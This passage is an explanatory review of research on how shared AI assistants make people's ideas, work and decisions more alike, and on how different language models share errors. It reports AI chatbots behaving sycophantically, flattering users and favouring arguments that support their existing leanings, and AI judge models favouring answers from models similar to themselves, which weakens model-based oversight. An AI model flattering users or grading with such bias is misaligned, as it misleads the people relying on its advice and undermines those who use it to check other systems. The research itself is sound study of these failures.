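Another of their experiments suggests that the firms' differences did not depend on judgment. Every stuck firm had to adopt the practice most common among the leaders. Discovery fell by 0.0099, but the firms became less alike. Every firm's combination was now unique, and two firms differed on 22.6 of the 48 decisions on average, up from 18.1 when they chose freely. The imposed practice suited firms badly in different ways, and they adjusted to it differently. So a group of firms can look diverse because each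 is coping with the same bad advice. Judgment made the firms' differences useful, but measuring diversity alone would not show this.

Judgment added very little to discovery in industries where firms were already similar. Being able to compare ten practices instead of one raised discovery by 0.0091 in the most diverse industries and by 0.0004 in the most uniform ones. If ten practices would all have nearly the same effect on a firm, it gains almost nothing by picking the best. Improving all ten equally doesn't make comparison more useful, because their effects still differ very little. Making the firms as similar as the design allowed reduced discovery by 0.0268, about thirteen times as much as building the catalogue from random firms instead of the leaders did.

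Firms with good judgment did not help those without it. Firms that could compare ten practices averaged about 0.684, and the others averaged about 0.667. The others' average stayed the same when the share of capable firms rose from a quarter to three quarters. A company with poor judgment therefore can't count on its competitors' judgment to make a shared source safe.

Almirall and Tucci mention generative AI as a motivation, citing an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI-generated ideas made stories more creative but more alike. They call the connection to their model "an analogy, not an empirical claim about a particular technology." By that analogy, using an assistant that recommends the same design to every company is like copying the leader, while using one that offers several designs, which each company tests on its own plant, is closer to using the catalogue.

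The analogy is weakest in how firms judge practices. The simulated firms calculate for free exactly how a practice will perform before they adopt it. Shaw and Nave's participants, by contrast, usually followed the chatbot's wrong answers when they consulted it. Companies might also ask the assistant which of its suggestions suits them best. Their judgments would then come from the same source as their options, and a mistake about which valve suits which tank could reach all of them.

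Almirall and Tucci's 2026 model fixes each firm's ability to judge at the start. In Denrell and colleagues' model, from the same year, people acquire the ability to use others' findings through their own inquiry, and they inquire less when copying is easy. A company that relied on local judgment to keep a shared assistant safe would need to give its staff a reason to keep developing that judgment.

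### Practices that outlive their usefulness

At round 200, Almirall and Tucci disrupted some of the simulated industries by changing part or all of the landscape, so that firms' existing decisions produced different results. In the manufacturing example, this would be like local suppliers raising their prices, which lowers the score for small stocks and nearby suppliers from 9 to 4.

After a complete redraw, 93.4% of the practices stayed in the catalogue because they were still common enough among the leading firms. But the differences in how well the practices would suit a given firm had shrunk by 42%, and choosing carefully among them was temporarily no better than making random changes of the same size. Someone judging the practices by how many leading firms used them would have seen almost no sign of this change.

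The gap arises because the catalogue records what successful firms do, without any later check that it still works. The gap closed fairly quickly in the simulation, as firms learned about the new landscape and the catalogue began to be useful again within about five rounds. Almirall and Tucci also tried keeping some of the old practices. This raised the average firm's performance by 0.0013 when the landscape hadn't changed and lowered it by 0.0038 after a complete redraw.

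An assistant trained mostly on text from before a change might resemble the old catalogue, because a practice that thousands of documents recommend will still look well supported. Collins and colleagues similarly found that their abstract AI harmed the population's knowledge if it updated too rarely, especially in a fast-changing world. Neither result applies to an assistant that consults current test results.

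### Why disruption helps uniform industries and harms diverse ones

In Almirall and Tucci's simulation, a complete redraw lowered discovery in diverse industries and raised it in uniform ones. One might expect diverse industries to cope better with such a disruption, because some of their firms will happen to suit the new conditions. The table gives the best performance any firm had found by the end.

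| Share of firms with a unique combination before the disruption | No disruption | A quarter redrawn | Completely redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.7108 | 0.7136 | 0.7160 |
| 79% | 0.7278 | 0.7249 | 0.7242 |
| 98% | 0.7402 | 0.7340 | 0.7317 |

Firms in the uniform industry had run out of improvements because they had climbed to similar local peaks, and the catalogue, built from similar firms, contained little that could help them. When the landscape changed, most of those positions were no longer peaks. Immediately after a complete redraw, 99.5% of firms could improve by making a single change, and over the whole simulation the uniform firms made an average of 23.8 such improvements instead of 12.7. They also lost little, because their shared knowledge had not been very useful.

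The diverse firms were still improving when the disruption came, and they had a useful catalogue to lose. The redraw also gave them new improvements, but these didn't make up for the knowledge it destroyed. The effect changed from positive to negative when about 68% of firms had unique combinations, though this figure depends on the simulation's details.

The reversal concerns the change that disruption causes, but diverse industries still finished ahead in every case. A diverse industry ended 0.021 higher after a complete redraw than a uniform industry with no disruption. A uniform industry would also have gained slightly more from a modest increase in diversity, from 40% to 57% unique firms, than it gained from a complete redraw.

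Unlike March's simulated organization, Almirall and Tucci's firms can adapt even when they are all alike, because each sees its own results after every change. If a company shares an assistant with its competitors, its recovery may therefore depend on how quickly it sees its own results.

Access to new improvements was not enough by itself to raise discovery. When firms could make only single changes and had no catalogue, a complete redraw did not measurably raise discovery in uniform industries. Even when discovery rose, the best firm gained but the others did not necessarily. When Almirall and Tucci strictly limited each firm to 20 changed decisions in each half of the simulation, a complete redraw raised discovery in the uniform industry by 0.0025 but lowered the average firm's performance by 0.0082.

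## Experiments on whether AI users' ideas, work and decisions converge

The firms in Almirall and Tucci's simulation became more alike when they copied a leader. Experiments with people have found that AI also makes stories, product ideas and other creative work more alike, though usually only slightly. People's decisions can converge too, even when the assistant tends to agree with whoever is using it. There is much less evidence about beliefs, and most of the experiments lasted a day or less.

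### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One worked without AI, one could ask GPT-4 for a single three-sentence story idea, and one could ask for up to five ideas. Of the writers with access to GPT-4, 88.4% asked for at least one idea.

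Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI. Stories by writers who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher on novelty and 9.0% higher on usefulness than stories written without AI. Usefulness here meant how well the story suited its audience and how well it might do as a book. Writers who had scored lower on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most, while the highest scorers did about equally well with and without AI.

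To compare the stories' content, Doshi and Hauser used an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose a model described each report with only two numbers, one for how much the report is about heat and one for how much it is about pressure. Reports at (4, 3) and (3, 4) would have a similarity of (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A report only about heat, at (5, 0), and one only about pressure, at (0, 5), would have a similarity of 0. Real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers, which rarely have such clear meanings.

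Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average of the other stories in its group and multiplied the similarity scores by 100. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Stories written without AI spanned 8.1 points, so these increases amount to 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Stories by writers with access to AI ideas were also about 5% more similar to those ideas than stories by people who had never seen any.

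Doshi and Hauser compared this to a social dilemma, since each writer is better off using AI but together they produce a narrower range of stories. March's simulation has a similar conflict, because fast learners benefit from the variety that slow learners preserve.

This homogenization of work may not extend to beliefs. Two reports that reach opposite conclusions about a valve may score as very similar because both discuss the same tank and temperatures.

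### The average effect across studies

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared creative work done with and without generative AI. On average, AI made people's work more alike, and publication bias did not explain the result. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.334). If scores for how similar each piece is to its peers follow a bell curve, a random AI-assisted piece would score higher than a random unassisted one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

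Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that many of the studies used embeddings to measure how varied the work was, while others used ratings by human experts. The homogenizing effect was strongest when people had to propose solutions to a defined problem, such as how to improve public transportation, and weaker for very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Most problems at work are defined, so companies may see more convergence than the average suggests. But defined problems also have fewer good answers, so some of the convergence may come from more people finding them.

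Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel's meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), estimated a much larger loss of diversity, 0.86 standard deviations. It covered 28 studies, but only four contributed to this estimate, so de Rooij and Biskjaer's figure is probably more reliable.

In a few of the studies that de Rooij and Biskjaer combined, participants did new creative tasks after they had stopped using AI. Their work was still more alike, which suggests the AI had influenced how they thought as well as what they handed in. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary. They also found a small loss of variety in studies of real essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, although other things changed over those years too.

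Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, reviewed research in which Reddit posts and scientific writing became less varied in style as AI use spread. They argue that a narrower range of language can narrow how people reason, since people learn from the text around them and AI models learn from people's text. The evidence they review is stronger for the loss of variety in style than for the narrowing of reasoning. But losing that variety can matter even if everyone's reasoning stays the same. They also describe findings that AI-written text makes it harder to infer an author's characteristics. A manager who could once tell from an engineer's hesitant writing that the engineer was unsure may miss this when AI makes everyone's writing equally fluent.

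How much people's ideas converge also depends on how a tool selects the results it shows them. Warwick Business School's *AI bubbles* describes a 2025 study by Moran Lazar, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues on "ideation bubbles", clusters of similar ideas that form when everyone sees the same popular results. They added a layer to Google Search that displayed conceptually varied results instead of grouping similar ones at the top. They tested it in a laboratory with 104 people and in an online contest where 245 people from more than 40 countries proposed ways to reduce household food waste. People using the modified search produced twice as many distinct clusters of ideas as people using the ordinary one, and their ideas were more creative.

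The study compared two search tools, so it doesn't show how much a chat assistant narrows people's ideas. It does suggest that people who share a source can still have varied ideas if the source offers variety, much as the catalogue did for Almirall and Tucci's firms. Experts benefited most from the modified search, and Lifshitz and colleagues think this is because experts are better at connecting distant ideas. In Doshi and Hauser's study, by contrast, the least creative writers benefited most from GPT-4.

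### Consultants and a misleading assistant

Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and a group of academics tested GPT-4 on 758 of the firm's consultants in 2023. They asked 385 of them to develop and market a new shoe, and gave the other 373 a business case with one right answer. Within each group, they randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in using it.

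*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the journal article on the experiment, reports that human graders scored work on the shoe task 30% to 34% higher for consultants with GPT-4 than for those without it. BCG's own article on the experiment, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), reports that the ideas of consultants with GPT-4 were 41% less diverse. GPT-4 tended to answer similar prompts with responses that were very similar in meaning, and consultants who edited its answers added little variety.

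The experiment may overstate how much ordinary work would converge. All the consultants had the same question and could paste it straight into GPT-4. Colleagues on a real project usually work on different parts of it, so they would ask different questions.

The consultants also had little incentive to change GPT-4's drafts. They ranked about 17 percentile points lower on quality for every 10% by which their final answer differed from the draft. Weaker consultants may have edited more, so this doesn't prove that editing made the answers worse. But a consultant who wanted a good grade, and the bonus that depended partly on it, could reasonably have decided to leave the draft alone. As in Doshi and Hauser's dilemma, nobody's grade depended on whether their ideas differed from everyone else's.

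Ideas can become more alike while still differing in quality. Candelon and colleagues reported that GPT-4 greatly reduced differences in performance, but they based that analysis on grades assigned by GPT-4. In the journal article, human graders' scores varied slightly more among consultants with GPT-4 (standard deviations of 0.52 and 0.61) than among those without it (0.45).

In the business case, consultants had to decide which of a fictional clothing company's three brands deserved investment. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. The spreadsheet seemed to contain enough information, but interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the conclusion. The table gives the share of consultants who answered correctly. We can also use these shares to calculate how often a panel of five consultants picked at random from each group would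 get the answer wrong.

| | Right answer | At least three of five wrong | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 2.9% | 0.009% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 16% | 0.22% |
| GPT-4 with training | 60% | 32% | 1.0% |

The consultants worked separately, so they could not copy from each other. A panel that voted on the answer would still be five to eleven times as likely to have a majority who were wrong if all its members had used GPT-4. These figures apply only to a problem that GPT-4 gets wrong. On other problems, the same panel might do better with GPT-4 than without it.

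The training included a warning about relying on GPT-4 for this kind of task, yet the trained group did worse than the untrained one. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, so it may be due to chance. Candelon and colleagues suggest that the training made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4.

GPT-4 also made wrong answers more convincing. Graders who didn't know the right answer scored how clear, coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. Wrong recommendations written without AI averaged 5.3 out of 10. GPT-4 raised the scores of wrong recommendations by 1.4 to 1.8 points, after adjustment for consultants' backgrounds and earlier work. This may matter as much for error correction as the drop in accuracy, because a manager who can't redo an analysis often judges it by how well the author argues for it.

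The consultants used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023. Current models would probably solve this case, so the accuracy figures are out of date. However, people's tendency to accept a confident wrong answer is not specific to that model, as Shaw and Nave found with reasoning puzzles in 2026.

### Technical and commercial proposals at Procter & Gamble

In a similar experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, 791 professionals spent a day in 2024 developing solutions to real problems from their own business units. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs with one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side. The researchers randomly gave half of the individuals and pairs an assistant based on GPT-4, or on GPT-4o in the July sessions. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that, compared with the solutions of individuals without AI, those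 of pairs without AI were 0.24 standard deviations better, those of individuals with AI were 0.37 better, and those of pairs with AI were 0.39 better.

Graders also rated how technical each proposal was on a scale from 1 to 7. Among people who worked alone without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose market-focused ones. With AI, this difference disappeared.

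The company could have lost diversity in this way, but not necessarily. Suppose three R&D employees' proposals score 5, 6 and 7 without AI, and three commercial employees' proposals score 1, 2 and 3. If all six score 4 with AI, the company has lost that variety. If each department's proposals score 2, 4 and 6 with AI, the company still has a wide range of proposals, but an employee's department no longer predicts how their proposal will score.

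The Procter & Gamble results look more like the second case. Individuals from both departments produced a mix of technical and commercial ideas when they had AI. Pairs without AI tended to produce ideas at either the technical or the commercial end of the scale, presumably because one member dominated. Ideas from pairs with AI covered a similar range of technical depth but were spread more evenly across it. On this measure, AI seems to have helped expertise spread between departments, since people working alone with AI achieved a balance that otherwise required a colleague from the other department.

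Even so, the AI-assisted proposals were more alike in meaning, according to a note in *The Cybernetic Teammate*. Part of this similarity may come from shared wording and layout. AI added about 500 words to proposals that averaged about 380 without it, and in many AI-assisted proposals the assistant wrote more than three quarters of the sentences. Proposals can therefore cover the whole range from technical to commercial and still repeat many of the same ideas or phrases.

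Whether the company becomes worse at correcting errors depends on what its people know, which the experiment did not measure. An assistant can help a commercial specialist submit a technical proposal without giving them a chemist's knowledge. If a chemist still reads the proposal, the company has lost nothing and may have gained a better starting point. But if the company replaces pairs with individuals using AI because their proposals are about equally good, there may be nobody with the other department's knowledge to check for mistakes.

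One part of the experiment tested how well people judged their own work. Each person or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI. Choosing at random would have picked the best idea 20% of the time. The ideas chosen with AI were still better overall, because AI had improved all five.

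*The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that the assistant's encouragement made people less critical of their ideas, or that people understand an idea less well if they developed it with AI. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and some participants may not have used AI when choosing. The gap between each group's best and worst ideas was about the same with and without AI, so AI doesn't seem to have made the ideas too similar in quality to tell apart.

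Two other results count against the worry about shared assistants. March had warned that technology that makes results more reliable might also make outstanding results rarer. At Procter & Gamble, 15% of pairs with AI produced a solution that ranked in the top tenth, compared with 5.8% of individuals without AI. Pairs without AI fell in between and did not differ significantly from pairs with AI. AI also did not make the Procter & Gamble participants overconfident. Those who used it were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect their solution to be in the top tenth, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident when they had a chatbot.

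### Advice that agrees with the user

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether AI advice makes people's decisions, rather than their written work, more alike. The experiment covered 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investing money, forecasting the stock market, supporting a public policy and sharing money with a stranger. It focused mainly on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and support what they already think. If an assistant tells everyone they are right, people who start out on opposite sides should move further apart.

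Each participant made ten decisions. Before each one, they said which way they were leaning, such as toward giving a stranger a lot or a little. They then decided either without help or after talking to an AI chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the average decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions, and counted a smaller gap as convergence.

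The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. It still narrowed the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if people who lean toward generosity give $4 without advice, people who lean the other way give $1, and the standard deviation is $2, the chatbot would reduce the gap from $3 to $2.56.

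The gap narrowed in 10 of the 30 kinds of decision and widened in one, counting only changes that were at least marginally significant. Even if the chatbot had no effect, one or two of 30 tests would show a widening at this level of significance by chance. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected AI to push the two sides apart.

The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user than if it didn't, about twice the ordinary chatbot's figure. This extra sycophancy made people converge less than they did with the ordinary chatbot, but it didn't drive them apart. The gap between the two sides was not significantly different from the gap among people who had no chatbot.

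Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people learn something from the advice and adjust for the flattery. If an assistant calls every sound valve "excellent" and every doubtful one "good", an engineer who knows its habits will hear "good" as a warning. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least once a week converged more than people who used it less often. Employees who consult an assistant every day may therefore converge more than the average participant did.

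Some of the convergence was toward correct answers. On decisions with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, and people converged more when the chatbot mentioned a number close to the correct one. But convergence was about as strong on decisions that depend on personal values, such as how much to give away, which have no correct answer.

The measure leaves out differences within each side. It would show convergence whenever the two averages moved closer, even if people who leaned toward generosity disagreed more with one another. Participants also decided alone, with no colleagues to persuade or consult.

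The choice of chatbot does not seem to explain the results. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model. Newer models showed no trend toward more sycophancy. Participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable, so developers may have little to gain from making their models more flattering.

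### How flattery could protect a review panel

The arithmetic of the five engineers shows how sycophancy could help a group while hurting each member. In this version, the assistant misses 5% of flaws when it judges for itself. As before, each engineer would miss 20% of flaws alone and adopts the assistant's verdict half the time. But in some consultations, chosen at random for each engineer, the assistant repeats the engineer's own first impression instead of giving its own verdict.

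| How often the assistant repeats the engineer's view | Each engineer's miss rate | All five miss together |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 12.5% | 0.39% |
| 25% of the time | 14.4% | 0.16% |
| 50% of the time | 16.3% | 0.058% |
| 75% of the time | 18.1% | 0.028% |
| Always | 20% | 0.032% |

The more the assistant flatters the engineers, the worse each one performs. But when it flatters them half the time, the panel's joint misses fall to about a seventh of what they are with an honest assistant. This happens because the engineers keep more of their own judgments, which differ from one another.

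An assistant that always repeats the engineer's view is equivalent to no assistant, so a company could get this protection more cheaply by telling some reviewers not to use one. This protection also depends on one objection being enough to stop the document. If it takes three, the panel lets through 4.2% of flaws with an honest assistant and 5.8% with one that always flatters. Many documents have only one reviewer, and for those flattery is only harmful.

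A sycophantic assistant can't create disagreement where there is none. It might have encouraged the engineer who doubted the 40°C limit to speak up, but if all five had started out trusting the figure, it would have given each of them more reasons to trust it.

### From decisions to beliefs

Most of these experiments did not measure participants' beliefs directly. Doshi and Hauser compared stories, and the experiments at BCG and Procter & Gamble compared submitted work. In the BCG case, a consultant who recommended the wrong brand probably believed in the recommendation, though some may have pasted in GPT-4's answer without thinking much about it. Conlon and Schwardmann came closest to measuring beliefs, because participants stated one directly in a few of their tasks, such as forecasting the stock market or estimating a probability from new evidence. After talking to the ordinary chatbot,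 their participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision.

Conlon and Schwardmann also describe other researchers' experiments in which ordinary assistants had little effect on people's attitudes. Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that standard models did not change people's attitudes on four highly polarized political issues, though models explicitly instructed to agree or disagree with users sometimes did. Sun and Wang (2026) found that people's attitudes toward self-driving cars changed little after a conversation with an AI, although people came to trust an AI more if it agreed with them without flattery.

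Political attitudes may be a hard test, since people have often held them for years and know the arguments on both sides. An engineer who has never thought about how hot a storage tank gets has no long-held view of it, and is more like Shaw and Nave's participants, who faced unfamiliar puzzles and usually accepted the chatbot's wrong answers when they consulted it.

An assistant that favors one side is more dangerous than one that agrees with everybody. Sycophancy draws users back to the different views they started with, but a fixed slant would move them all toward the same view. Conlon and Schwardmann cite five studies as evidence that developers can build persuasive AI. The slant need not be deliberate. Sourati and colleagues cite studies in which models tended to express mainstream opinions and the assumptions of wealthy Western societies. Since the model gives similar answers to millions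 of people, even a slight slant could move many of them a little in the same direction.

An assistant could also affect error correction by changing how colleagues check their beliefs, even if those beliefs become no more alike. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason asked people to work out the rule behind a series of three numbers by proposing further series. Many proposed only series that fit their first guess, so they never found out that it was wrong. Batista and Griffiths (2026) found that AI use may make this habit worse. If five engineers had five different wrong explanations for a failed valve, and each asked an assistant only for evidence supporting their own, they could all remain wrong.

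## Whether different AI models make the same errors

An engineer who doubts the assistant's answer about the 40°C limit can ask another company's model. The second model will often expose an error if the two models make unrelated mistakes, but if they tend to make the same ones, its agreement will seem to confirm the answer while adding little evidence. In tests of hundreds of models, different models shared errors far more often than expected by chance, although the most accurate models also made fewer errors.

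### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that when two models both missed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would produce. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, pairs matched on 60% of these questions on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

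These baselines probably make the models look more alike than they are, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If 70% of the models that miss a question choose one plausible option and the rest split evenly between two others, a random pair of those models will match about 54% of the time. But comparing two models' answers will still not reveal a mistake they share.

Kim and colleagues then examined why some pairs of models made more similar errors than others. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company raised the rate of matching errors by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture (the basic design of the network) raised it by 7.6. On Helm, accuracy mattered more. When two models of average accuracy both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate,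 the rate was about 74%.

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

### Why raw agreement misleads

A manager comparing two assistants might simply count how often they agree. But two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

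(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared would agree if each spread its mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means that the pair agrees no more often than chance, and a CAPA of 1 means that the pair always agrees.

For example, two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions will both be right 81% of the time. They will also choose the same wrong option 0.3% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 / 3), so they agree on 81.3% of questions by chance. The observed agreement in this table is made up.

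| Each model's accuracy | Chance agreement | Observed agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.3% | 85% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 60% | 0.40 |

The accurate models agree more often, but the inaccurate ones are more alike in their mistakes.

CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. If one model gives two options 51% and 49% and another gives them 49% and 51%, their top choices differ even though their probabilities are nearly identical. CAPA counts them as agreeing about half the time on that question.

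Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. This held on two benchmarks and within the individual subjects those benchmarks covered.

### When one model grades another

Developers and companies often use one model to judge another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The 39 models also answered multiple-choice versions of the questions, which showed how accurate they were and how much their mistakes resembled each judge's.

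Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favored models similar to themselves. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. The judges also favored similar models from other families. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and a judge's scores was between 0.35 and 0.65 for all nine judges.

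Shared errors can produce this bias without any preference for a familiar style. A model judging without an answer key can only compare other answers with its own. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, this method overrated most models less accurate than that one, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions the first model had missed. At the chemical company, a checking model that also used the 40°C limit would approve the faulty calculation and reject a correct one based on 50°C.

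### Whether the pattern holds for 2026 models

Newer models still share many of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Five smaller models that anyone can download were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

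Errors were about as correlated across companies as within one, averaging 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models. Error correlation was less consistently linked to accuracy. On a dataset of safety-related responses, the errors of GPT, Claude and Grok had a correlation of 0.60, but the Gemini models' errors were hardly more correlated than those of the small models.

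In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. The models' errors overlapped so much that together they were equivalent to only about two independent opinions. On the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent opinions in three datasets. But Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so a mistake that most people made would not have counted as a human error.

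Correlations between the errors of pairs of models can understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from pairwise correlations.

Liu (2026) reports more encouraging results in *LLMs as a Jury*, which tested models from four families on the same problems. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer on 60 competition mathematics problems, but they did on 3% of graduate-level science questions. On 30 of the competition problems, choosing an answer based on the four models' agreement was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for choosing the most common of 12 answers from one model.

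Chen's and Liu's results are compatible because models can all be wrong yet give different answers. If the answer can be any whole number, wrong answers tend to scatter, and users can tell from the disagreement that some models are wrong. But if the question is whether a valve is large enough, the only answers are yes and no, so every model that gets it wrong gives the same answer. An engineer would therefore learn more by asking several models to calculate the required valve size than by asking them whether the valve is large enough.

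Shared errors have persisted into 2026, and Hossain and colleagues' results mostly fit the earlier finding that more accurate models have more correlated errors. It is less clear that models grow more alike with every release, because these studies mostly compare stronger and weaker models available at about the same time. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) followed successive releases, but it used questions with no wrong answer, such as "Name a tree." GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist, as did Claude models until the fifth generation, which reversed the trend. After accounting for the models' tier, Parikh found no overall trend.

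### What makes the errors alike

Models may share errors because they learn from much of the same text, because developers train them in similar ways, or because some learn from other models' outputs. Developers rarely disclose enough about training for outsiders to separate these causes directly.

Hard questions don't seem to explain most of the similarity in models' errors. Kohli simulated judges that found the same items difficult but otherwise erred independently. In the main dataset, difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Hossain and colleagues also found that adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlations between leading models. However, they measured difficulty by how well the small models did, and Kohli measured it by how much people disagreed. Neither measure would fully capture questions that are hard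 mainly for leading models.

Parikh's census offers some evidence that word frequency in shared text only partly explains why models give the same answers. Asked to name a tree, 105 models answered "oak" 95% of the time. The models' favorite answer was the most common word in only 14 of 96 categories. Its average share of answers was 63%, compared with the 12% it would have had if models answered in proportion to word frequency. Common words were more likely to come up at all, so the text still matters.

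Training methods may help explain why different models make the same errors. Parikh examined three families of models with versions available from different stages of training. The models moved most toward the common answer after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example responses. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. Later training on preferences may matter less. When Hossain and colleagues gave three small models such training, their average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153.

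*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared models that sorted political texts into categories. On two tasks, the errors of models that generate text overlapped about 2.2 times as much with each other as with those of RoBERTa, an older kind of model. But RoBERTa also differs in training data and size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of its design. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues of Mamba, an alternative to the usual design, suggests that a new design may not be enough to make errors different.

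*Preference Leakage* (2025) gives more direct experimental evidence that models become alike by learning from other models' outputs. It trained models on 30,000 examples, varying the share that came from one other model between 10% and 70%. A judge model related to that other model favored the trained models more as the share rose, with no threshold below which the bias disappeared. Because the experiment controlled the share, it is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of finished models. However, it measured favoritism and did not test whether the models shared factual errors.

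Similarity between models seems to carry over from one kind of task to another. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how similarly 38 models structured their answers to ordinary chat prompts. More similar models also shared more wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the relationship was modest. Tieman and Markou suspect the cause is common training data, designs and procedures, and perhaps training on other models' outputs, but they did not test this.

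### How varied the models' factual claims are

A model can also narrow what people believe by telling everyone the same few facts, even if they are all true. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured this by asking 27 models about 155 topics with 200 differently worded prompts. They split the responses into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

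The measure of variety is the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the model's actual claims. A model that makes four claims equally often scores 4. If one claim accounts for 70% of the total and the other three for 10% each, the model scores about 2.6.

Models' claims became more varied over successive releases in every model family except Qwen, which counts against the idea that AI is steadily narrowing what people read. But every model's claims were less varied than those in the top web pages from a Google search. GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621 on average, compared with 3,110 for the web pages. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, and giving models search results made their claims more varied.

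These scores measure how much one model's claims vary, not how much two models differ, and Wright and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true. Two models could each make thousands of varied claims and still make the same mistake about a storage tank. The results also depend on people asking in different ways, so five engineers who paste in the same question will probably see much less variety.

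### Faulty questions and wrong labels

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly will appear to share an error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But the benchmark had roughly 12,000 questions, and the key was right for most of the 160 that all 37 models missed.

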